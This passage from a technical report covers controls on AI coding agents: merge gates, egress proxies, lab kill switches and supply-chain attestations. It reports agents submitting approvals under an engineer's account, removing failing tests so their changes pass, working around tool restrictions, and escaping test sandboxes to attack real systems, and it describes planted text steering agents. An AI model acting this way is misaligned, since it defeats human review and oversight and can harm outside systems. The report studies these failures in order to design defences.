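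The study covers one firm with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and manages the two people who answered the questions. The transcripts came only from Manji's computer, so the study couldn't determine whether agents also submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common agent-submitted approvals are elsewhere. It is much stronger evidence that these approvals can satisfy a correctly configured gate, because the transcripts contain the commands that submitted them.

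Giving each agent its own account would help but wouldn't be enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. Manji proposes listing only people in the code-owners file and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule, and only people could change the branch protection. Bashi hadn't yet tried this, and its agents were still using the lead's account three days after the study period ended.

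### How closely people review agents' changes

Public repositories provide far more data on review, although it is older. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, analysed 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The AIDev dataset supplied 21,855 pull requests by agents, and the MOSAIC-3M dataset supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people.

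The study focuses mainly on pull requests that change both an application and its deployment infrastructure, such as test pipelines or container settings. These made up about 4.5 per cent of the agents' pull requests. Because they tend to be larger than others, Soualhi and Suleiman paired each one with an application-only pull request in which the same agent changed a similar number of application files. The paired pull requests also had to match on programming language, the part of the application affected and whether they touched tests. This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M.

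Changes made by people received a review about equally often whether they included infrastructure (73 per cent) or not (72 per cent). For agents, the results differ between the two datasets. In AIDev, changes that included infrastructure received a formal review slightly more often than others (53 per cent against 48) and took longer to merge (a median of 16.6 hours against 3.5). In MOSAIC-3M, they received a review less often (36 per cent against 53) and there was no clear difference in merge time, though the smaller sample makes this result less certain. Of the agents' infrastructure changes, 43 per cent in AIDev and 56 per cent in MOSAIC-3M merged without a comment or review from anyone else, typically within about half an hour.

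The study's best-known figure, that an agent's authorship reduces the odds of human review by 63.7 per cent, comes from a smaller group: 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M whose authors had no formal role in the project. Other people reviewed 82.7 per cent of the human authors' changes and 63.6 per cent of the agents'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these shares give

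odds for people = 0.827 / 0.173 ≈ 4.8

odds for agents = 0.636 / 0.364 ≈ 1.7

The second figure is about 63 per cent lower than the first, and adjusting for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity hardly alters the result. The share of changes reviewed differs by 19 percentage points, so it would be wrong to conclude that people review agents' changes 63.7 per cent less often.

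Even the 19-point gap may overstate the difference in attention. Merging requires write access, so a maintainer, or automation that a maintainer set up, must have accepted each change. The study counts visible comments and reviews, but a maintainer can read a change without leaving either. A maintainer may also have asked for the work. If an agent then opened the pull request under a bot account with no role in the project, it would count in the data as a stranger's contribution.

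The data is also dated, because both the agents and the review tools have changed a great deal since mid-2025. Most of the AIDev sample (77 per cent) came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. AIDev lacks the file lists for nearly 95 per cent of Claude Code's pull requests, so it provides little information about Claude Code.

Soualhi and Suleiman also describe a problem that doesn't depend on these figures. A pull request can change the definition of the tests that are supposed to check it. If an agent removes a failing test from the pipeline, the remaining tests pass and the pull request can be merged. The study recommends that projects require a human code owner to approve changes to test pipelines and infrastructure files, and turn off automatic merging for those changes. For the invented firm, this would take a few lines in the code-owners file.

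An earlier study found that reviewers do treat some agent changes more cautiously. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from an earlier version of AIDev, with data up to the third quarter of 2025. It identified 1,293 whose main purpose was security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. Of those that had closed, 61.5 per cent had merged, compared with 77.3 per cent of other agent pull requests. The security changes stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with less than 7 minutes for the others.

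Size explains most of the gap in merge rates between security changes and others. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, security changes merged about as often as others. In the group with the longest descriptions, 53 per cent of security changes merged, compared with 60 per cent of others. Security changes written by people in the same projects merged 79 per cent of the time, but that comparison doesn't adjust for size.

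The two studies are compatible, but they share a source of data, so they aren't independent. Reviewers spent longer on large or sensitive changes, while many ordinary ones went through in minutes. A company that wants a person to look at every change to its login code should set the gate to require that, because neither study suggests that reviewers will reliably notice which changes need it.

### Whether an AI reviewer's approval should count

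Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let customers count an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, towards the number of approvals a merge requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is in public preview and off by default. An administrator can turn it on for an organisation or for individual repositories, and can limit the file paths that Copilot may approve. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, just as it cancels a person's.

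A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The September notice gives no separate rule for approving that agent's work. Administrators should test how approvals apply to that work before turning them on, because otherwise one vendor's models might both write a change and provide its only approval.

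The main argument for AI approval is the volume of pull requests. The invented firm's agents and bot open 600 a week, or 15 for each of its 40 engineers. At 20 minutes per review, that takes each engineer five hours a week. If the number grew tenfold, reviewing them all would take each engineer 50 hours, more than a working week. Engineers who kept to five hours could review only one pull request in ten.

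Growth on that scale has already happened at Anthropic, which reports merging about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure seems closer to a peak than an average. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) says the company's chart shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure.

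Anthropic responded partly by moving its automated tests to after the merge but before deployment, according to Manji. Passing the merge gate then no longer shows that a change works, so the check at deployment has to establish this. Cox had argued for a similar shift in 2022, because the light tests that finish before a review miss faults that appear in longer tests or in real use. Cox suggested treating a change as submitted only after it had run in production for a day. A company that moves its tests this way has to make sure that nothing important runs directly from the main branch, which may now contain untested code.

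Moving the tests doesn't settle who should approve changes. Manji reports that Anthropic's engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line, and that its review agents comment on nearly every pull request but don't approve any. mabl's *How we built a system for AI agents to ship real code* describes the same division at a software-testing company with 75 repositories, where an AI reviewer can block a change but can't approve it, and a person makes the final decision. The reasoning is that letting in a bad change is worse than losing some time to a mistaken block.

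Human approval is worth keeping only if the person adds something to the check. Both Bashi engineers thought their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real financial data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs after passing in the official one. The other engineer said their reviews added little when they "read the diff on its own, like a model would". This suggests leaving most line-by-line reading to models and asking people to check whether the change does the right thing.

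A second model may share the first model's blind spots, so it may not be an independent check. A person who only checks the second model's findings may share them too, as Manji notes. Because a reviewing model reads the change, text planted in a code comment could influence its decision. A model also can't be held accountable for the result. However, an approval under Copilot's name is less misleading than many of those at Bashi, because anyone who reads the record can tell that a model gave it.

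The dispute depends on how many harmful changes each kind of reviewer would catch, which none of these studies measured. The number of changes also matters. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays roughly doubled as its engineers used AI more. If a gate lets through a fixed share of faults, doubling the merges will about double the faults that get through, so the gate has to catch a larger share as agents produce more code to keep that number from rising.

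For now, the evidence supports limited use of AI approval. The invented firm could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and keep human approval for login code, database changes, infrastructure and the files that define the gate. The firm should not count AI approvals wherever it tells customers or auditors that a second person accepted the change.

When code comes from outside the company, the reviewer may also know nothing about the agent that wrote it. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes that the project treat such code only as evidence of what the contributor wants. The project's own agent would write a new version under the project's rules, and people would decide first whether to accept the idea and then whether to merge the code. This keeps a stranger's code out of the repository, but it adds several steps, and planted text could still influence the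 project's agent. Zhang and Sun have tried it only in a simulation of seven already merged pull requests, so its effect on reviewers' workload is unknown.

### Actions that never reach the gate

In the invented firm, 9,400 of the 10,000 weekly actions never become pull requests, so a merge gate can't stop them. They include every live database call and cloud command. The PocketOS deletion was one such action. Requiring approval for infrastructure plans brings some live changes under review, but only if the agents have no credentials to make those changes directly.

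The gate also cannot stop an agent from reading data. An agent that copies customer records changes no code, so there is nothing to merge. Kubernetes admission control does not check read requests either. The firm has to control reads at the tool gateway or in the database.

The merge gate also comes too late for code that the test pipeline runs before anyone has approved it. A reviewer who rejects the pull request keeps the code out of the main branch, but the code may already have deleted data or sent it out. Holding every test run for approval would prevent this, but agents need quick test results to correct their work, so it is usually better to limit the pipeline to a test copy of the database.

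## Controls placed at the network edge

The network edge is the last place where an organisation can stop an action before it reaches an outside system. A rule there applies to every program on the organisation's machines, whichever vendor made it and whether or not anyone has registered it. A coding agent on a laptop, a forgotten script and the bot that updates third-party software all use the same connection to the internet. But the edge also has the least information. It usually receives the name of the destination and the address of the machine making the request, but nothing about the task.

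### How egress control works

Strict egress control has five steps, and many organisations leave out the fourth.

1. **Refuse by default.** The organisation lists the destinations its machines may contact, and the network refuses all others. A list of forbidden destinations would be of little use, because anyone can set up a new website in minutes.
2. **Force traffic through a proxy.** The proxy is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of other machines. A firewall drops outbound traffic from anywhere else, so a program that ignores the proxy gets no connection at all. The proxy should also look up the addresses of websites, because a lookup is itself a message that leaves the company.
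3. **Match the destination.** A program asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, and the proxy compares the name with the list.
4. **Decrypt and inspect.** Encryption hides the contents of most web requests from the proxy. To read them, the proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, using a certificate that the organisation has installed on its machines, and opens a second connection to the destination.
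5. **Log.** The proxy records the time, the machine, the destination, the amount of data and the decision.

Some of the invented firm's agents work on its build machines, which need only a few destinations. Their list could be this short:

```
code-host.example:   allow
model-api.example:   allow
packages.example:    decrypt; allow downloads, refuse uploads
anything else:       refuse
```

Suppose an agent on a build machine needs a software library. Its installer requests a connection to `packages.example` through the proxy. The name is on the allowlist, so the proxy opens the connection, decrypts the request, checks that it is a download and forwards it.

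The library's documentation contains planted text instructing the agent to send a settings file to `files.example`. The agent requests a connection through the proxy, which refuses because the name isn't on the list, so nothing leaves the firm. If the agent then tries to connect directly, the firewall drops the traffic. The log shows that a build machine requested an unfamiliar host just after installing a library, which somebody should investigate.

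The proxy has to compare whole domain names. PT Security's *PT-2026-6486 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, in which the check on web requests covered only the start of an address. An outsider could have registered a longer domain name that started with a trusted one, and Claude Code might then have contacted it without asking the user.

Decrypting traffic gives the proxy readable copies of passwords and tokens, which an intruder there could collect. It also breaks some programs, which accept only the destination's own certificate. Most firms will want to decrypt traffic only where the destination's name doesn't give them enough information.

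In the invented firm, a proxy at the network edge that sees only host names can assess only the 2,500 web calls, which make up 25 per cent of weekly actions and 8 per cent of the potential harm by weight. If it could also read the 400 commands sent to the cloud provider, it would cover 29 per cent of actions and 69 per cent of potential harm. But someone would have to write and maintain rules for those commands, and the proxy still couldn't identify which user had asked for each one. A tool gateway can do the same job with more information.

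An allowlist suits build machines much better than engineers' laptops. An engineer looks things up on hundreds of sites, and a list long enough to avoid constant complaints will include many sites that accept data from anyone.

### Site-wide proxies, sidecars and kernel rules

A proxy can run beside a single agent instead of at the boundary of the whole site. This small proxy, called a sidecar, carries the agent's traffic and often runs in the same group of containers. An organisation can also write rules for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every packet a machine sends.

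| | Site-wide proxy | Sidecar beside each agent | Kernel-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic it receives | Whatever leaves the site | Everything its agent sends, including to internal systems | Everything the machine sends |
| What it can match | Host names, and requests if it decrypts them | The same | Numeric addresses, ports and often the account that sent the traffic |
| What its log shows about the actor | Usually just the machine | The agent | The machine, and sometimes the account |
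| Main way round it | Another connection to the internet, such as a phone's | An agent that somebody starts without a sidecar | An administrator's account on the machine |

Kernel rules are poor at allowing some websites and blocking others, because many sites share one IP address and a site's address can change without notice. They work well for a single simple restriction, such as "this machine may contact only the proxy". A sidecar needs such a restriction, since otherwise the agent could open its own connection.

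In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other open-source projects, published a design that combines the two. It creates a network boundary for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent's outbound requests go through NGINX, a widely used web server and proxy, and kernel rules drop any outbound traffic that bypasses it. The example configuration allows two destinations, the NGINX project's website and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

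NGINX also records each request in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. Users' requests to the agent pass through the same copy of NGINX, so an investigator can match what a user asked for with the outside calls the agent then made, which an ordinary edge log doesn't allow.

The post's author ran the design and the language model on a single machine, but doesn't report trying to get past the boundary or measuring delay. Most companies use a model in a vendor's cloud, so they would have to add the vendor to the list of allowed destinations, and the vendor would receive nearly everything the agent reads. CNCF also acknowledges that restricting where an agent can communicate doesn't make its decisions correct or safe, and that the proxy is one more component that somebody has to secure and monitor.

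### The argument for enforcing rules in the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network is the natural place to enforce privacy and security rules for agents. It contends that too many existing defences rely on the agent to police itself, even though planted text can make a model act against its instructions. Network engineers have spent decades connecting machines they had no reason to trust, so they already have methods that don't depend on the machine's cooperation.

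One of these methods comes from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks that puts the rules in a central controller and enforces them through simple switches throughout the network. Tran and colleagues take from it the principle that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. This is Anderson's "always invoked" condition applied to a network.

The end-to-end argument, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in 1984, seems to weigh against enforcing controls in the network. It concerns which functions belong in a network and which belong in the machines at its ends. Their best-known example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network delivers every packet perfectly, a disk or a program at either end may corrupt the data, so the ends still have to compare the copies. Engineers often shorten the argument to "keep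 the network dumb". Read that way, it implies that a network shouldn't be used to check what agents send.

Tran and colleagues reply that the argument favours endpoints only for jobs they can do completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, and a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks. A control outside the agent can monitor every outbound flow and, they write, do the whole job itself.

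The first half of this reply is a convincing objection to rules written in prompts, but a weaker one to sandboxes and per-agent credentials, which still work when the model has been misled. The second half is harder to accept, because the paper concedes that rules about destinations can't judge content. Such rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from disclosing too much to an approved one. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on what the user wanted and what the data means, and that information is at the endpoints.

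The paper's answer is to bring some of that information to the enforcement point. It borrows from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. Medical details may be appropriate in a message to a health application and a violation in a message to a restaurant-booking service. The check would be a function such as

check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels),

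where the labels describe the kinds of data in the message. It would run each time data passes from one agent or service to another.

In the proposed architecture, every agent has a sidecar. The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear-cut requests and sends the others to an engine that considers the data, the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. It can allow the request, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user. A control plane, which the agents can't reach, writes and distributes the rules but doesn't decide individual requests. Each sidecar is therefore both a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point.

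Agents would also start with no access to outside destinations. For each task, they would receive capabilities that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The organisation could revoke these capabilities. Hardy's capability for the Tymshare compiler worked on the same principle, but it specified only a file. Tran and colleagues leave open how finely to divide such permissions when protecting private information.

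These sidecars would intercept the agent's tool calls, file access and memory operations, as well as its network traffic. Many of those actions never cross a network, so the design is closer to a tool gateway for each agent than to a firewall. It therefore supports enforcing rules outside the agent more than it supports enforcing them at the network edge.

The engine that judges context gets some of that context from the agent, so an attacker who controls what the agent reports may get a harmful request approved. The mechanism also covers only what agents send. Filtering what they receive would be much harder, because the sender of a malicious message can choose a channel that the sidecar can't inspect.

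Tran and colleagues propose this architecture but don't test it. They give no figures for how many leaks it would stop, how often it would block legitimate work or how much delay it would add, so a supplier can't cite the paper as evidence that such a product works.

### Two laboratories that cut off internet access

The strictest egress control is an empty allowlist. Two AI laboratories adopted something close to this in autumn 2026, after their own models took unintended actions online.

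Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

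Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents.

A list of approved destinations would probably not have prevented the unwanted form submissions. If a rule based only on the host name lets an agent visit a website, it also lets the agent submit forms there. A decrypting proxy could have allowed pages to load and blocked the form submissions.

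A shortened link hides its final destination from a check on the link itself. But if the program that follows the link is behind a forced proxy, the request for the final destination goes through the proxy separately, and the proxy can check it.

An offline environment also isolates agents only if it is configured correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* quotes Anthropic's account of earlier tests in which Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access" but was online because of a misconfiguration. Models in those tests attacked real systems, including a company's website. The same outside partner had built all of these evaluations.

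Anthropic has since added a classifier that doesn't depend on the network settings. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's barriers failed more seriously. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models with reduced safeguards got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved its test security, but agents got out of a sandbox again in September, and the company paused training for a second time.

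OpenAI responded by moving the training and evaluation of its frontier models into offline environments, which it announced in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access as one of several layers. Another layer is a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

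OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that takes effect where the model runs, not at the network edge. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it.

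The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores earlier permissions so the system doesn't have to look them up each time. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to distrust this shortcut. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

The 35 seconds are hard to compare with the 2.5 hours in the title of Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. That agent ran for 2.5 hours after reaching the internet, so the figure includes any time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitor has decided to stop the job. They are also too long to prevent a mistake as fast as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

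Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing further actions, whatever network route it has found, but may not stop a script the agent has already started. A company that buys its agents from vendors can't install this control because the vendors run the models, but it can get a similar effect by revoking an agent's identity at the tool gateway.

These cases are useful mainly as evidence about the barriers. Two organisations with a great deal of expertise wrongly believed that they had isolated their test environments. The cases are little help in estimating how often an ordinary coding agent will try to get past a network rule, since the laboratories were testing unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards.

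### What the edge lets through or never receives

The most common gap in an allowlist is a permitted destination that serves many customers. The invented firm's build machines may contact the code host, which also stores other people's repositories. A rule that permits the host therefore also permits an agent to send customer records to a stranger's repository. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* recommends restricting calls to the user's own account. The edge can do this only if it decrypts the traffic and can identify the account from the request. Some services can instead be set to accept a customer's machines only for that customer's account, and it is worth asking a supplier for this before buying a decrypting proxy.

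Traffic between internal systems may never reach the edge. In the invented firm, the database is inside the network, so 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly actions take place behind the boundary. An agent could delete every table without making an outside connection. The area inside the boundary is the "implicit trust zone" that Rose and colleagues want organisations to keep small. A sidecar would receive the agent's database calls because it runs beside the agent.

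Internal network barriers aren't enough on their own either. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run.

The firm's vendor-hosted agents take another 500 actions a week from machines the firm doesn't own, so rules at its network edge can't affect them. Together with the internal database calls, which also bypass the edge, these make up 65 per cent of all actions but only 22 per cent of the weighted potential harm.

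For those agents, the firm depends on whatever limits the vendor offers. In September 2025, Willison described one such limit, a list of permitted domains that developers can set for Anthropic's web-fetching tool. Willison considered this much stronger protection than the tool's default limits on which addresses the model may fetch. The list works like an allowlist at the edge, but it is stored in the settings of one vendor's tool, and the vendor enforces it. The firm would need an equivalent for each of its other vendors, and its own proxy log would not record what any of these agents sent.

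## What software supply-chain attacks show about where checks fail

Attackers have been getting past reviews, build systems and package registries for years, so there is a longer record of failed checks for software supply chains than for agents. A software supply chain is the path a program takes from its author to its user. It has five stages:

1. **Source.** An author changes the code.
2. **Review.** Someone else approves the change, usually at a merge gate.
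3. **Build.** A server turns the approved code into a program that computers can run.
4. **Publication.** The developer releases the program under a name and version number, often through a public registry.
5. **Installation.** A user, a build machine or an agent downloads the program and runs it.

### Changes that entered after review

In 2020, intruders got into the build system of SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitored the networks of companies and government agencies. They altered the code while a build was running, so the change never appeared in the source that SolarWinds' developers worked on. SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update with a valid signature.

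In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, released two versions with a back door. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years earning that position. The release archives contained a script that was missing from the public repository, so people who reviewed the repository did not see everything that Linux distributors downloaded. The rest of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data.

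The third case involves GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows when code changes. Many workflows use components that other people maintain. In March 2025, an attacker altered one of these, tj-actions/changed-files, and moved its version labels to the altered code. Projects that had chosen a version by its label received that code the next time their workflows ran. Schneier (2025) reports in *Critical GitHub Attack* that more than 23,000 repositories used the component and that the attack probably began with a breach of another component. Not all of those repositories lost secrets (the passwords and keys that workflows use).

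| Attack | Check in force | Stage where the change entered | How people found it | Another check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The vendor's signature on each release | Build | The security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network, almost nine months after the first altered release | A second build of the same source on a separate system, and a comparison of the results |
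| xz | Open source code and a trusted maintainer's signature | Publication | The engineer Andres Freund looked into logins that had become about half a second slower, five weeks after the first release | A comparison of the released files with the repository |
| tj-actions | Each user's choice of a version | Publication, under existing version labels | Monitoring on build machines flagged an unfamiliar network destination, within about a day | Pinning the component by hash |

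In all three cases, someone noticed strange behaviour after installation. This suggests that controls at the last stage are worth having even when the earlier checks are good. For example, if a firm had allowed its Orion server to contact only a short list of destinations, the intruders could not have sent instructions to the back door. The cases don't show that the earlier checks were useless, because an attack that a reviewer stops rarely becomes famous.

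The tj-actions method worked again a year later. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes an attack on trivy-action, a component that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels to code that stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so workflows appeared to finish normally. A project that had pinned the component by hash would have kept running the old code.

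### Workflows planted from hijacked accounts

In October and November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to plant workflows that copied secrets out of thousands of repositories. Researchers think different attackers were probably responsible for the two waves, according to Zorz (2026) in *Check your GitHub repos*, even though the waves look like one campaign. The October wave was a return of GhostAction, which GitGuardian had uncovered in September 2025, and the November wave is known as wfx-loot.

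The published counts for GhostAction differ because they cover different periods and accounts. *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the workflow reached 772 public repositories in September. In October, the attacker used the accounts of two well-known developers to plant it in another 345. The article also gives a total from the security company Socket of more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories from 7 to 9 October. The title of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) gives a much lower figure, which is consistent with the count for the two developers' accounts but not with the total for the whole wave.

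The wfx-loot counts differ because they describe different steps of the attack. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request to test whether a stolen credential could write to a repository, then planted the malicious code in only some of the repositories that passed. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains what most of the figures cover.

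| Count for wfx-loot | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4,837 accounts | Accounts that opened a test pull request |
| 61,764 repositories | Repositories that received a test pull request |
| 8,093 repositories | Public repositories whose default branch received malicious commits in the first 40 hours |
| 1,806 repositories, later 1,835 | Repositories where the malicious code is known to have run |

The last figure best measures the harm, and it is about 3 per cent of the second. The title of Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* describes the test pull requests better than the theft. Even so, 1,835 is a minimum, because researchers could examine only public repositories.

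### Whether branch protection was in force

None of these counts separates repositories with branch protection from those without it, but the reports show that the attacker got around it in some repositories.

Many of the repositories probably had no effective protection. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that the attacker pushed code directly to default branches, which branch protection blocks unless the account is exempt. In the GhostAction wave, one account changed 318 repositories in 16 minutes, too fast for anyone to have reviewed the changes. About five in six of wfx-loot's test pull requests went to repositories that the hijacked account owned. Owners can usually switch off protection on their own repositories, and so can anyone with a credential that carries their administrator rights.

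Where branch protection did exist, it failed in three ways:

- **Exempt accounts.** Some of the stolen credentials belonged to bots with permission to bypass branch protection, according to Bailey (2026), in *wfx-loot*.
- **Forged test results.** The malicious code reported that required tests had passed, as Zorz describes. A required test is only as reliable as the restriction on who may report its result. GitHub lets administrators name the app that must report it, which makes forgery harder.
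- **Unprotected branches.** Some of the planted workflows were on temporary branches. A rule on the main branch does not stop a workflow from running on another branch, where it may have access to the same secrets.

Unprotected branches matter most to a company that relies on checks made before code is merged. The remedy is to prevent unreviewed code from accessing valuable secrets, as with the invented firm's test pipeline.

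An allowlist at the network edge, which lets a build machine contact only approved hosts, would have blocked both versions of wfx-loot. The first version sent the stolen data to a few fixed addresses. After researchers published them, new copies of the code sent the data to a Telegram chat instead, so blocking the published addresses no longer worked. But an allowlist would not have stopped Gheist, a third campaign that autumn. Its planted workflow wrote the secrets to its own log on GitHub, and the attackers downloaded the log from there, so the build machine never contacted an unusual destination.

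Cleaning up was difficult. The wfx-loot attacker usually reverted the malicious change and deleted the record of the workflow run within a minute or so, which often left only a missing number in the run history. The code also tried to create new ways into victims' cloud accounts, and some of these still worked after the owner had replaced every stolen secret. Zorz reports that in more than 100 repositories, wfx-loot put its code into workflow files that GhostAction had planted. The owners had apparently not removed those files.

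### GitHub's changes of July 2026

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026), published on 28 July 2026, describes the measures GitHub had taken in the preceding months to protect GitHub Actions and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns. Outside researchers have measured the effect of one change to GitHub Actions. Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them.

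*Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found more than 13,500 branches that the Gheist attackers had created from over 850 hijacked accounts. Every run that Wiz examined in a public repository was still on hold, so none of those malicious workflows had executed. The hold doesn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, and Wiz observed malicious workflows finishing there.

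The hold worked well against one campaign but less well against the other two. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that GhostAction's workflow ran successfully in some of the affected repositories in October. In November, the wfx-loot code ran in at least 1,806 public repositories. The reports don't explain the difference. About 90 per cent of the repositories in the 8,093 count received the code inside a workflow they already used, which may look less suspicious to GitHub than a new workflow. That can't be the whole explanation, because GhostAction added new files.

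If the invented firm keeps its code in private repositories, as most companies do, the hold does not protect it. It could get some of the same benefit by requiring a person's approval before any workflow can use a production credential.

### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

Trusted publishing removes one thing that attackers steal, the npm password stored in a workflow. Instead, a developer tells npm which repository may publish a package, and npm accepts releases from that repository's workflow. The check happens at publication.

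*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by Bloom Security, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks. Bloom found that npm identified a repository by its name, not its permanent ID. Names on GitHub can pass to a new owner, who could then have published a package that npm treated as coming from the original project. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

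The malicious release would have come from a different repository with the same name, so a review of the original project's code would have missed it. A check at installation could have caught it by comparing the repository's permanent ID with the one recorded for earlier releases.

### How attestations connect the stages

An attestation is a signed statement of who made a piece of software, how they made it, and from what. If each step produces one, the person or machine installing the software can verify that every required step took place and that nothing changed between steps.

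Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public standard that grades this evidence. Its build levels are the most widely used part.

| SLSA build level | What the developer has to provide | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the program was built | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision, but not forgery |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service creates and signs | Changes to the program or its record after the build |
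| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Most tampering during the build |

Version 1.2 of the standard added a separate track for source code. Its highest level requires a review by two trusted people.

in-toto, which began as a research project at New York University, covers the whole sequence of steps. The owner of a project signs a *layout*, which lists the required steps, who may carry out each one and how their inputs and outputs must match. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of what went in and what came out. SLSA's build records use in-toto's format for attestations.

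Suppose the invented firm is about to deploy the change to its delivery charges. Its layout requires three steps. (Real hashes are much longer.)

| Step | Who has to sign | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A service that reads the code host's approval records | The proposed change | Source revision 7c1e |
| Build | The firm's build service | Source revision 7c1e | Container a94f |
| Test | The firm's test service | Container a94f | Container a94f |

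The deployment machine then verifies the container it has received.

1. It checks the signature on the layout with a public key that it already holds. If the key came with the container, an attacker could replace both.
2. It computes the container's hash and gets a94f.
3. It checks that the right service signed each of the three statements.
4. It checks that the hashes form an unbroken chain:

   approved revision = build input = 7c1e

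   build output = tested container = received container = a94f

5. It checks that the source came from the main branch of the right repository, which it recognises by its permanent ID.
6. It runs the container only if all of these checks succeed. A missing statement counts as a failure.

If an agent replaces the container after the tests, the hash changes and step 4 fails. A container built on a laptop fails at step 3.

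The SolarWinds attack is harder to stop this way. An intruder who controls the build service can change the code during the build, and the service will still sign a statement that container a94f came from revision 7c1e. All six steps then succeed. To catch this, the firm would have to build the same revision on a separate system and compare the hashes. That works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible.

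### What a valid attestation cannot show

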